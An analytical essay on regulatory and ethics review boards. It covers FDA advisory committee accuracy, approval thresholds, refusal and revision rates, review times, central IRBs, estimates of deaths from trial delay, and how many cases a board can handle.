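Panel members who talked more were also more likely to dissent. In *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022) counted the words that members spoke at 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016, all after the change. The average member spoke about 1,250 words, and each additional 100 words raised the odds of not voting with the majority by about 4 percent. Statisticians spoke about 370 words more than physicians, and women about 190 fewer than men. This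 doesn't show that talking makes people dissent, since dissenters may have more to explain, but it suggests that a chair who cuts off the longest speakers to save time will often cut off dissenters.

### Estimating how often committees are right

Canen and Iaryczower try to estimate how often each committee's recommendation is correct, using a model that covers a meeting from beginning to end.

Each product either deserves approval or doesn't, and nobody knows which. Members start with some belief about the chances, and what the company and the FDA's specialists say is evidence that shifts it. The model cuts this testimony into stretches of 300 terms. After each stretch, members update their belief by Bayes' rule:

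new log odds = old log odds + log [ P(testimony | good product) / P(testimony | bad product) ]

The odds here are the probability that the product is good divided by the probability that it is bad.

Members then decide whether to ask more questions or stop. More questions may prevent a mistake, but they take time, and the answers may lead a member's colleagues to a decision that the member dislikes. When enough members want to stop, the committee votes, and the majority wins. Each member votes yes if they think the product is likely enough to be good. The worse they consider approving a bad product, compared with refusing a good one, the surer they need to be before voting yes.

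Canen and Iaryczower applied the model to 803 questions from 361 meetings. They used software to identify the words members used to explain yes votes and no votes, and to score the testimony by how much it resembled each. They then used a statistical procedure to divide each committee's cases into two groups, and treated the group with more favourable testimony as the good products. They used members' votes, given what members had heard, to estimate how much assurance they needed before voting yes. They used the point at which questioning ended to estimate how many members had to agree to stop. In 14 of the 15 committees, the best estimate was all of them, so one unsatisfied member could keep the discussion going.

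By these estimates, seven of the fifteen committees make a correct recommendation more than 80 percent of the time, and four do so less than 50 percent of the time. The weak committees make different kinds of errors. The committees for antimicrobial drugs and for hormone and metabolic drugs approve nearly all good products but stop few bad ones. The committee for heart and kidney drugs stops nearly all bad products but refuses many good ones.

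Canen and Iaryczower then asked what would happen if these committees had the same preferences, or the same quality of information, as the cancer committee, which does well. Preferences explained almost all of the gap in performance. Members of the same committee differed little on any given case, so the weak committees' poor performance did not come from a few extreme members.

The finding that questioning the presenters helps comes from simulating reforms in the model. Removing deliberation lowered the chance of a correct recommendation by more than 10 percentage points in eight committees, and halving the time for it usually lowered the chance too. Letting a simple majority end the questioning tended to make recommendations slightly worse. Replacing the members with government scientists, or with people from top research institutions, often made recommendations slightly better, but no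 reform helped every committee.

These results depend heavily on how the model defines a correct recommendation. The model sorts products into groups by the words that presenters used, and a recommendation counts as correct if it matches the product's group. Canen and Iaryczower did not follow the products after approval. If a company described a dangerous drug persuasively and the FDA's specialists missed the danger, the model would probably class the drug as good and a vote for it as correct.

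The measure of testimony appears weak. The estimates for the cancer committee imply that a typical meeting, with about 58 stretches of testimony, would move members from even odds to odds of more than 100,000 to 1. Members that certain would seldom disagree, but the committee was unanimous on only 28 percent of its questions. The model probably overstates their certainty because presenters repeat themselves, so 58 stretches of testimony contain far fewer than 58 independent pieces of evidence. The beliefs the model estimates also predict votes poorly. When the estimated odds in a product's favour are 22,000 times higher, the share of members voting yes is only about 4 percentage points higher.

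This casts doubt on the finding about preferences. If a worrying table in the briefing papers put off the whole committee but presenters hardly mentioned it, the model would class the committee as reluctant to approve. Some of what it counts as preference may therefore reflect information that the software couldn't detect. The finding that deliberation helps is more believable, but it is less surprising, because the model assumes that members always interpret testimony correctly.

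## Whether boards are too cautious or too lenient

Two members who read the evidence the same way may still vote differently, because one wants to be surer before approving. How sure a board should be depends on what it stands to lose by wrongly approving and by wrongly rejecting.

### Where to set the bar

Suppose a proposal brings a benefit B if it is sound and causes a loss L if it is harmful, and the board thinks the probability of harm is p. Refusing it brings nothing either way. Approving it is worth (1 − p)B − pL on average, which is above zero when

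p < B / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the approval threshold that the stakes justify. If the loss would be as large as the benefit, the board should approve anything with less than a 50 percent chance of harm. The threshold falls to about 9 percent if the loss would be ten times as large as the benefit, and to about 0.1 percent if it would be a thousand times as large.

A board with a threshold of 0.1 percent will look much too cautious. Suppose it refuses 1,000 proposals that each have a 0.2 percent chance of doing harm. About 998 of them were sound, so a critic who learned the outcomes would count 998 false refusals against 2 disasters prevented. But the 2 disasters would have done as much harm as 2,000 sound proposals do good, so the board was right to refuse them all. Any board with a threshold above zero will sometimes approve a proposal that turns out badly, so one bad outcome doesn't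 show that it was too lenient.

A board is biased only if the threshold it applies in practice differs from the one the true stakes justify. It may have misjudged either the stakes or the probabilities. For example, a board that means to refuse anything with a risk above 0.1 percent, but overestimates every risk fivefold, will in practice refuse anything above 0.02 percent. Its decisions look the same as those of a board that overestimates the loss, though better data would correct the error about risk and might not correct the error about loss.

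### The argument from blame

People who expect boards to be too cautious usually argue that the victims of a wrongful approval are easier to identify than the victims of a wrongful rejection. The economist Alex Tabarrok makes this argument about the FDA in *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the free-market foundation FEE. Newspapers can find the people killed by a bad drug the agency approved, but nobody can tell which deaths a good drug it rejected would have prevented. Tabarrok calls these unidentified dead an "invisible graveyard".

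If officials feel the whole of a loss but only a tenth of a benefit, they will act as if B were a tenth of its real size. When the loss is really ten times the benefit, this lowers their threshold in the formula from 9 percent to 1 percent.

IFP makes a similar case about ethics boards. It describes how the deaths of two research volunteers, Nicole Wan in 1996 and Jesse Gelsinger in 1999, angered the public and helped bring about the federal suspensions of research at leading universities. A university could lose millions of dollars in federal funding, and boards had no comparable reason to fear turning down a good study.

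But IFP says that inspectors in those years focused on minor procedural lapses, such as incomplete records. SACHRP, the federal advisory committee, likewise found that inspections tend to emphasise what is easy to measure. A board that fears such inspections has much more reason to demand extra paperwork than to refuse a study because it looks dangerous.

Blame can also push boards and agencies toward approval. Patients with a fatal disease know which drug the FDA turned down, and they can campaign for it. A university board that refuses a study disappoints a colleague, and sometimes the university has money at stake. In the Gelsinger case, according to IFP, the university had licensed rights to a company in which the lead researcher held a financial interest, and it depended on that company for research funding. Fear of blame is a plausible reason for caution, but we need evidence of how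 boards and agencies behave to know whether it outweighs these pressures.

### Drug approval, disease by disease

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019) is the most careful attempt to work out the right standard for approving drugs. By convention, a useless drug should have at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what that chance should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States.

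Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, an earlier version, set out the method. In their model, a new drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects. They put the cost of approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, the average severity of harm from medical treatment, on a scale where 1 is death. The cost of refusing a drug that works is the severity of the disease it would have treated:

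severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + people with the disease)

All the figures are for a single year, and a year with a mild disability counts for less than a year with a serious one. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and the harm of approving a useless drug scores 0.07, so refusing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. A regulator should therefore approve the drug unless the probability that it is useless exceeds 0.71 / (0.71 + 0.07), or 91 percent. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, the threshold is 42 percent. The model then calculates the trial size and pass mark that minimize expected harm, including harm to trial participants and to patients who have to wait.

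| Disease | Severity | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% |

The final version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In the 2015 figures, the conventional 2.5 percent is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for the other five. But those five (chronic obstructive lung disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer) account for about three-quarters of all the patients on the list, counting anyone with two of the diseases twice. Montazerhodjat and Lo call it "uninformed and vacuous"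 to criticise regulators as too strict or too lax without specifying the burden of disease.

Tabarrok praises Montazerhodjat and Lo's paper, but it only partly supports him. If fear of blame had set the standard, we would expect it to be too strict for nearly everything. Montazerhodjat and Lo say that medicine took its usual error rates from other industries, especially manufacturing, which looks more like a failure to adjust a convention than like timidity.

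The exact percentages depend heavily on the model's assumption that half of all candidate drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60 percent worked, the best rate for pancreatic cancer would rise from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. If only 10 percent worked, the same equations would give about 4 percent, not far above the conventional figure. The model also assumes that every drug has the same side effects, though some cancer drugs are far more toxic than average. The ordering of the diseases is more reliable because it depends mainly on their severity. Unless good candidates are much rarer for the deadliest diseases, one standard can't be right for both pancreatic and prostate cancer.

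The calculation concerns the statistical standard for trials, not the votes of advisory committees, and the FDA's decisions are sometimes stricter and sometimes looser than those votes. The standard has also lasted. The agency has new guidance on trials that use Bayesian statistics, which could in principle weigh the two errors differently for each disease. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, expresses some disappointment that the first design method in the guidance is calibration to the rate of false approvals.

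Montazerhodjat and Lo also suggest that a panel of patients' representatives, perhaps joined by physicians, companies and others, estimate how bad each kind of error would be. The FDA would treat the estimates as advice and still make the decisions. This would separate how bad each error would be from whether a particular drug works, so critics could see which of the two they disagreed about.

### Unfamiliar proposals

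Reviewers can be hard on a proposal even when nobody will blame them for it. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 short proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

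Reviewers gave higher scores to proposals with a little novelty and penalized only those that departed furthest from existing work. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, and the closest scored 1.1 points lower than the most distant on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because specialists notice more faults. They found that the pattern didn't fit the idea that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

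The result about expertise is firmer than the result about novelty, because the researchers could randomly assign reviewers to proposals but could not randomise how novel a proposal was. They concede that highly novel proposals may in fact be worse. To show that the penalty for novelty was a bias, someone would have to fund many of the low-scoring novel proposals and find that they did better than their scores implied.

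Even if caution about untried ideas is a bias among funders, it might be reasonable elsewhere. A funder loses only its money when an odd idea fails, so it can accept a high risk of failure. A board that protects people from serious harm can accept much less risk, and a small chance of disaster is harder to rule out when nobody has tried something before. The finding about expertise implies that adding specialists in the subject will make any board stricter.

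### Do ethics boards overestimate risk?

Critics often quote the US health department (HHS) as admitting that some boards tend to overestimate the size and probability of foreseeable risks. IFP, for instance, writes that HHS recognised this in 2011. The words come from HHS's *Human Subjects Research Protections* (2011), a notice asking for comments on possible reforms, but the notice attributes the view to "critics" and cites a single paper, on research with children.

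HHS itself made a narrower complaint, that boards frequently sent studies to a full meeting when they used only procedures on the expedited review list, especially in the social sciences. To qualify for expedited review, a study must also carry no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. HHS thought studies confined to the listed procedures should rarely exceed that level, since researchers have long experience with those procedures. It considered making minimal risk the default assumption for these studies, which a reviewer could override by giving reasons. It also considered having a standing panel update the list from data on how much harm each procedure does.

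This is decent evidence that boards were too careful with low-risk research, but we can learn little from it about their judgement of dangerous research. HHS passed on a worry that reviewing surveys might leave boards less time for studies that could seriously injure someone. If so, the same board could be too cautious about small risks and too lenient about large ones.

To test directly whether a board is too cautious or too lenient, its members could write down the probability of a serious injury before they approve each study. After a few hundred studies, the board could compare the average estimate with the share of studies in which a serious injury occurred.

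### How often ethics boards refuse

Boards rarely refuse applications outright. In 2015, British boards refused 5 percent of the applications that went to a full meeting, according to *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* (Dixon-Woods, Foy and colleagues, 2016). They approved 24 percent straight away, most with minor conditions, and gave the other 71 percent a provisional opinion. They approved 99.9 percent of this last group after the researchers made revisions.

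Little had changed by 2023–24. HRA's *Annual report research ethics committees RECs England* reports that 70 percent of applications other than drug trials received a provisional opinion. Boards must now first give every drug trial a provisional opinion, so that the applicant gets one combined answer from the board and the drug regulator. Of 608 drug trials, the boards eventually approved 94 percent and refused 4 percent.

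Figures from single boards in other countries are mostly similar. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* reports that an Italian board rejected 20 of 822 trials between 2014 and 2018, and *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* describes a Thai board that turned down about 2 percent of clinical studies. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* found no rejections among 138 applications. In at least one exception, described in *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review*, a board failed to approve 56 of 215 proposals. Fifty of those 56 had been in expedited review, which is normally meant for safer studies.

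A low refusal rate may mean that a board is lenient, but it may also mean that bad proposals are stopped in other ways, as they are at the surveillance court. The Israeli military's board rejected 19 of 329 proposals over three years. According to *Ethical standards for medical research in the Israeli military*, a preparatory office had already turned away 13 others as beyond repair. In an older study summarised in the National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research*, a board deferred 13 proposals. Researchers revised nine, which the board approved, and abandoned the other four, so those four were stopped without being refused.

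Dangerous or defective studies that boards approved are better evidence of leniency. Boards approved flawed designs in the 1982 experiment, and one approved GAO's invented device. The famous deaths are harder to interpret. Nicole Wan died because researchers accidentally gave her too much of an anaesthetic, which a board reading the plan might not have been able to prevent. Jesse Gelsinger's case is stronger evidence against the review system. Investigators found that he had not been fully told of the known risks of the gene therapy he received, and boards are responsible for reviewing consent. They also found that nobody had corrected departures from the approved plan or failures to report injuries. These cases don't give a rate, so they can't show whether boards approve too many dangerous studies or only the few that any workable threshold would let through.

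### Demanded changes

If ethics boards are too cautious, it probably shows in the changes they ask researchers to make, which they often request. The Thai board requested revisions to 85 percent of clinical studies. *The activity of French Research Ethics Committees* reports that only 31 percent of the studies approved in France in 1994 got through without revisions. The Italian board sent back 21 percent of trials in 2014 and 57 percent in 2018, when it rejected none.

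The threshold formula extends to changes. Suppose a change costs C and lowers the probability of harm from p to q. It is worth demanding if

(p − q)(B + L) > C

If the possible loss is a thousand times the benefit, a change that sacrifices 1 percent of the benefit is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of harm by more than 1 in 100,000. A board that deals with grave dangers should therefore demand many small precautions. But a change that improves neither safety nor participants' understanding is wasteful however large the possible loss.

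Many of the changes that boards demand seem useless, or at least seem to address mistakes a clerk could have caught. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a study of applications that boards did not approve at first review. In 87 percent of them, the problems included breaches of procedure, missing information, spelling mistakes or documents that contradicted each other. The Italian board's main reasons were legal and administrative points, consent and privacy. Other demands were more substantial. The Thai board commented on the sample size in about half its clinical studies, and a third of the Israeli board's revisions were extra precautions for soldiers who volunteered.

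Britain tried to reduce the number of provisional opinions by giving six boards an ethics officer, who checked each application before the meeting and could agree on corrections with the researchers. The HRA hoped that members would then approve more studies on condition that the researchers made the corrections. Dixon-Woods and colleagues compared these boards with 18 others and found no significant effect. But this wasn't a fair test of the scheme, because in 31 percent of cases the officer and the researchers had no contact before the meeting, and nobody was allowed to amend the application itself. One board in the study had given provisional opinions to only 25 percent of its applications the year before. It may have received unusually good applications, but more likely much of the demand for resubmission at other boards was habit.

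None of these studies checked whether the changes protected anyone. Coleman and Bouësseau complained in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?* (2008) that countries were spending more and more on ethics boards without finding out whether participants were any safer. SACHRP was still asking for that research 15 years later. Some changes surely help, such as when the WHEAT boards made the researchers reword a passage that might have misled parents about their baby's safety. Others may do harm. HHS reported complaints that consent forms had become long and technical and had come to protect institutions more than participants.

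The effect of a board's revisions would be easy to measure, at least for consent forms. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read either the original form or the version the board demanded, then test what each group understood. If the board's version did no better over several studies, the board could stop asking for that kind of revision.

### Whether ethics boards do more good than harm

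The strongest critics of ethics boards, among them the legal scholar Carl Schneider and the physician Simon Whitney, hold that the boards do more harm than good. They argue that serious injuries in research are rare and that boards have never shown they prevent many of them, while review is certain to burden every study. They point to the time it takes researchers, the studies researchers give up on, and the patients who wait longer for a treatment. Some critics attribute thousands of deaths to such delays.

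Defenders reply that injuries may be rare because of review, and that Tuskegee was only one of the scandals that led to the 1974 act. They also object to counting only injuries. A researcher who deceives people about what they are agreeing to has wronged them even if they come to no harm, and the federal rules rest partly on that principle. Anyone who accepts it will set L higher, so a stricter board will seem justified.

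Their other argument is that boards deter harmful studies. Suppose that without a board, researchers would carry out 30 harmful studies in every 1,000. Because they know a board will read their plans, they submit only 10, and the board refuses 8. The board has prevented 28 harmful studies, but its refusal rate counts only the 8 it refused. If it had deterred all 30, it would have had no harmful studies to refuse.

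This is a good argument against abolishing boards on the grounds that they rarely refuse studies, but it doesn't show that boards do good overall. Researchers who expect a board to object also drop sound studies, and the records don't show those either. We also can't credit boards with all the improvement since the 1970s, because professional standards and public attitudes changed too.

The critics have their strongest case with low-risk research. When veterans' hospitals began exempting a larger share of their studies, audits found no significant rise in serious harms, though the audits could have missed one. The case for review is much stronger where a study could kill someone, and many reformers accept that. HHS's 2011 notice proposed relaxing several kinds of review but kept the full board for anything above minimal risk. IFP wants to let researchers choose their board but would still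 require them to have one.

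## What review costs in time, and how many cases a board can handle

The critics who blame ethics boards for thousands of deaths do so because review adds weeks to useful research. At an American university, a study that goes to the full board usually waits between three weeks and three months for a decision. It is harder to establish how much of that wait the board causes, and whether the research would otherwise have started sooner.

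### Published review times

Some boards publish their review times every quarter. Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) covers studies that received a final decision in the third quarter of 2026. Mount Sinai's *IRB Quarter 3 (Q3) Dashboard* (2025), from a New York medical school, covers the third quarter of 2025.

| Type of review | Boston, median | Boston, three-quarters finished within | Mount Sinai, median |
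|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 22 days | 41 days | 60 days |
| Expedited | 5 days | 11 days | 36 days |
| Exempt | 7 days | 17 days | not given |

An expedited review at Mount Sinai took longer than a full review in Boston, so the institution can affect review time more than the level of review does. But Boston's full board decided only nine studies that quarter, taking from 1 to 109 days each, so a few slow cases could change its figures a lot. Boston's exempt studies also took slightly longer than its expedited ones, so keeping a case away from the board's members doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

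These times run from submission to final decision and include the time researchers spend answering questions. In Boston, the median full-board study spent 21 days in the board's office and 1 day with the researchers, although one team took 53 days. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) reports that applications in New South Wales took 77 days on average in 2012, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. The researchers presumably spent much of that time making changes the committee had asked for, so a pointless demand wastes their time as well as the committee's.

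Researchers can also lose time before they submit anything. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one hospital study through 14 boards. The researchers at each site took an average of 45 days to submit their application, and the boards then took 14 days to approve it. No board's published figures would include those 45 days. Patel and colleagues suspect that confusion about the regulations caused some of the delay.

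*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017), one of the largest studies of review times, examined 807 clinical trials at five University of California campuses. Approval took longer where each staff member had more studies to handle, and when a trial needed checks by other offices, for example to look for biological hazards or work out who would pay for patients' care. The median approval time was 85 days at the two campuses where half the trials needed three or more of these extra checks, and 58 days at the three where only 15 percent did.

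Some boards were also much slower than others at the same university. Of the 15 boards in the study, 3 had a median committee review time of 57 days, compared with 28.5 days for the other 12. These 3 handled 30 percent of the trials but produced 82 percent of the exceptionally slow reviews.

Caligiuri and colleagues sent the boards' directors monthly reports on their data, and the median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third. But the study included only trials that researchers submitted and boards approved within 2014. Slow reviews that began late in the year were therefore more likely to be left out, which may explain part of the fall. The study also didn't measure the quality of the reviews, so it doesn't show whether the faster ones were as careful.

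### Independent boards

Independent boards appear to be much faster than university boards, but the best-known figures come from companies that sell independent review. IFP used published times from three of them, WCG, Advarra and BRANY, and compared BRANY's times with those of a single veterans' hospital between 2009 and 2011. A company has an incentive to start counting late and to advertise its easier cases, and a veterans' hospital from that period may not be representative of universities today.

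IFP also describes researchers who took two and a half years to get approval for a rare-disease study of stored tissue samples. Their university made them use its own application writer, who took six months to write a first draft. An independent board, shown an anonymous description of the study, estimated that its review would have taken about seven days and cost $1,105. This was an extreme case, and the estimate was a sales quote.

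Some evidence that independent boards are faster comes from people with no commercial interest in the claim. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*, describe a university board in Cincinnati that reviews stroke trials for hospitals across the United States, and concede that independent boards may typically be faster than their own. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* cites a study of company-funded trials in which boards acting for several institutions took a fifth as long as local ones. Independent boards are probably faster, but nobody has shown by how much for comparable studies, or whether they find as many problems.

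### One board for many sites

A trial that runs at 40 hospitals may need approval from 40 boards, and much of this repetition seems to achieve little. Check's *Literature Review*, a summary of research on multi-site trials, describes a Parkinson's disease trial in which 37 sites used their own boards. The sites made an average of 5.2 changes each to the consent form, and about three-quarters of these inserted the institution's standard wording. The forms became longer and harder to read. No board made a substantive change to the trial itself, and the reviews cost $107,544 in fees and labour, or about $2,900 per site.

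This is good evidence of waste in one trial, but it can't show what 37 boards would do with a dangerous trial. More readers have more chances to notice a flaw, unless each assumes that another has already checked. Jerry Menikoff argued in 2010 that repeated review encourages this assumption, and may protect participants less than review by a single board that knows it is responsible.

A single board is usually faster too. In another study that Check summarises, sites that used the National Cancer Institute's central board got their reviews 34 days sooner on average and saved about six hours of staff time.

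The most widely cited comparison comes from INVESTED, a trial of two flu vaccines in patients with heart disease. According to *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model*, 13 sites ceded review to an outside board and got approval in an average of 81 days. The only site in the comparison that kept its own review took 121 days. Because this was a single site, the 40-day difference could easily be due to chance. IFP also describes the site as the trial's central institution, so it may have had more to arrange. Published averages for academic medical centres, at 103 days, are a fairer comparison and reduce the gap to 22 days. The study had no proper control group, and the outside review cost more than the estimates for local review.

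One European study, by contrast, found that central review was slower. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* tracked the approval of a brain injury study in 18 countries. Approval took a median of 138 days where a central board reviewed the study first and 50 days where a local board did. The countries differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that central boards are slow in general. But some of the countries required a second approval, and where that happens a central board only adds a step.

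American hospitals often add the extra step themselves. Linke and colleagues complain that hospitals still carry out their own reviews after agreeing to accept the Cincinnati board's decision. *ACTIV trials* reports the same problem in trials of COVID-19 treatments. Each hospital must also sign a legal agreement before it can rely on another board, and the first agreement can take a very long time. In the children's device trial that *Navigating the challenges* describes, the first hospital needed 11 months to get approval through a shared board, but later hospitals averaged one month.

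The United States already requires a single board to review most federally funded research conducted at several sites. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced its requirement in 2018, and the Common Rule's took effect in 2020. Neither usually applies to company-funded trials. The FDA regulation in force in February 2026 allows institutions to share a review but does not require it (CustomsMobile, *Cooperative research*). The FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed making shared review compulsory. In June 2026, BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) reported that the change still needed formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year. That August, the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) listed it as part of the government's regulatory agenda for the year. The FDA does not appear to have published a final rule since.

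### Whether review holds up the research

A slow review delays a trial only if everything else is ready. Goyal, Schibler and colleagues studied how long hospitals took to join nine large heart trials in *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* (2021). About half the sites signed their contracts first, then waited a median of 30 more days for regulatory approval, which includes ethics review. The other half got approval first, then waited a median of 46 more days for a contract, so a faster board would have made no difference to them. Start-up took almost nine months on average, so even at the first group of sites the wait for approval after signing was a small part of the total.

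Researchers still disagree about whether review boards delay trials. Joshua Pearce, who wants dying patients to have more say over the risks they take, argues that they do. Min-Fu Tsan objected that Pearce had given no data to show this, and Pearce replied in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (Pearce, 2026). The best example in his reply is a redesigned process called Real-Time IRB, which cut review from 63 days to 18.8. The old process was therefore slower than it had to be, but the trials may not have started 44 days sooner, since some of them may have been waiting for contracts. Pearce also cites a stroke trial whose sites took a median of 784 days to open after the first submission to a regulator, but ethics boards were responsible for only part of that time.

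### From delay to deaths

Two of the boards' critics, Whitney and Schneider, have proposed a way to calculate how many people die when regulation delays a trial:

deaths = eligible patients per month × reduction in risk of death × months of delay × rise in use of the treatment

Their example is ISIS-2, a trial that tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug on about 17,200 heart attack patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. American hospitals admitted 760,000 heart attack patients in 1987. If 31 percent were suitable for clot-dissolving treatment, that makes 19,633 a month. The treatment prevented about 5.6 deaths per 100 patients. Before the trial, at most 1 percent of suitable patients got it, and by 1998 the figure was 76 percent, a rise of 75 percentage points. Whitney and Schneider put the delay at eight months, which gives

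19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75 ≈ 6,600

Their published total is 6,538, and the difference looks like rounding.

The formula uses the final level of use, although doctors took years to reach it. This is valid because how quickly use rises doesn't affect the total number of patients who miss out, as long as the delay doesn't change that speed. Suppose the share of patients who get a treatment climbs slowly from 1 to 76 percent, and the whole climb starts eight months late. Over the years, as many patients miss out as if use had jumped straight to 76 percent, eight months late.

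Whitney and Schneider's choice of eight months is much more questionable, because the delay came from slow recruitment in the United States, not from an ethics board spending eight months reviewing ISIS-2. Patients in the United States had to sign a 1,750-word consent form, while in Britain a doctor could just mention that the patient would be taking part in research. Britain recruited 177 patients a month and the United States only 12. If the United States had matched Britain's rate, the trial would have finished about eight months earlier.

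This assumes that the consent form caused the whole difference. American cardiologists may also have been less interested in the trial, or busier with other research. Even if the form was the only cause, nobody knows how many patients the United States would have recruited without it. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, estimated a delay of only six months, which gives about 4,900 deaths. If Americans had enrolled at the British rate per head of population, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner, which gives about 16,500 deaths by the same formula.

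The formula also assumes that if the trial had finished earlier, doctors would have started using the treatment earlier by the same amount of time. This holds only if the researchers would also have published sooner and doctors had no other source for the same findings. If doctors were about to adopt the treatment because of another trial, the delay to ISIS-2 caused fewer deaths than the formula gives.

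Hunter makes three further objections. The first is that researchers should get informed consent whether or not a regulator requires it, so the time it takes should not be attributed to regulation. This is a strong objection to the ISIS-2 figure, though someone who thinks a short conversation is enough for an emergency patient could still attribute the extra time taken by a 1,750-word form to regulation. The objection doesn't apply to the weeks an application spends waiting for a meeting.

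Hunter also points out that ISIS-2 was unusually successful, and that delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider accept that trials like ISIS-2 are rare. But a few of them can still make the average number of deaths from delay high. Suppose review delays 100 trials by two months each, and only one is as valuable as ISIS-2. By the formula, the delay to that one trial causes about 1,650 deaths, or 16 for each of the 100 trials. If review really did delay all the trials and one in a hundred was that valuable, which are both guesses, it would have to prevent a lot of harm to make up for those deaths.

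Finally, Hunter argues that researchers do other useful work while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly changes. That seems right, but patients also care when results arrive. If a laboratory produces ten results a year and each arrives two months late, patients wait two months longer for every one. The wait is harmless only if the study would have been delayed anyway, for instance because the staff were still finishing an earlier project.

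Whitney and Schneider acknowledge that even a perfect estimate of deaths from delay would leave out the lives that review saves. We can reasonably conclude that delaying a valuable trial can kill many people, but not that ethics boards killed 6,538 people in this case.

### How many cases a board can hear

Time also limits how many cases a board can decide. Trace and Kolstoe report that an English ethics committee meets once a month and considers about six studies in four hours, or 40 minutes each. England had 67 committees when they wrote, which together could discuss about 400 studies a month at that rate.

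If an organisation had 10,000 cases a day that needed this kind of discussion, at 40 minutes each, they would take about 6,700 hours and occupy about 830 boards sitting eight hours a day. With 12 members on each board, that is about 10,000 people. If staff or a screening rule referred only one case in a thousand, a single board could hear all 10 referred cases in six hours and 40 minutes.

That figure leaves out preparation. If members needed an hour to read each file, they would spend 10 hours reading for each day's meeting, and the work would fill the time of slightly more than two boards. Serving on a board that sat every day would also be a full-time job, whereas serving on an English committee takes one afternoon a month plus reading.

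### Why queues grow

A board that can hear 12 cases a day can fall behind even if it receives an average of only 10, because cases arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. The board can't save idle time from a quiet hour for a busy one. The closer it is to full capacity, the longer it takes to clear a backlog. With 10 new cases a day, a backlog of 10 takes five days to clear, because the board hears only two more cases a day than arrive. With 11.4 new cases a day, it takes almost 17 days, and another busy spell is likely to come before then.

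If cases arrive at random and most are short but a few are very long, the average wait is

wait = average time per case × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the board's capacity in use. With 40 minutes per case and an eight-hour day, this gives:

| New cases per day | Capacity in use | Average wait, in sitting hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 40 minutes |
| 9 | 75% | 2 hours |
| 10 | 83% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
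| 11 | 92% | 7 hours 20 minutes |
| 11.5 | 96% | about 15 hours |
| 11.9 | 99% | about 79 hours |

Going from 6 cases a day to 9 adds an hour and 20 minutes to the average wait, while going from 11.5 to 11.9 adds eight working days. If every case took exactly 40 minutes, the waits would be half as long but would grow in the same way. At 12 cases a day or more, the queue keeps growing. In the earlier example, if the screening rule referred 1.5 cases per thousand instead of 1, the board would receive 15 cases a day and be about 60 cases behind after 20 working days.

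Adding a second board reduces the average wait from 200 minutes to about 8, if the two boards share the 10 daily cases and each takes the next one from a common list. Both boards would then be idle more than half the time, so an organisation that wants to save money will be tempted to cut one. That would return the average wait to 200 minutes and leave little room for more cases.

Most ethics boards seldom meet, which delays applications. If a board meets once a month, an application that arrives at a random time waits about two weeks on average for the next meeting, even with no queue, and another month if the agenda is already full. Caligiuri and colleagues found that boards which met more often had shorter review times. Their study covered only five campuses, however, so other differences between them could explain this.

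### What overloaded boards do

A board with too many cases can let the queue grow, spend less time on each case, or pass cases to somebody else. Outsiders can see the queue most easily. A board that receives 15 cases a day can keep up, and keep its published review times short, by cutting its discussions from 40 minutes to 25. But in Canen and Iaryczower's simulations of FDA committees, less time for questions usually made recommendations less accurate. An organisation that judges its board by speed should also record how long members spend on each case.

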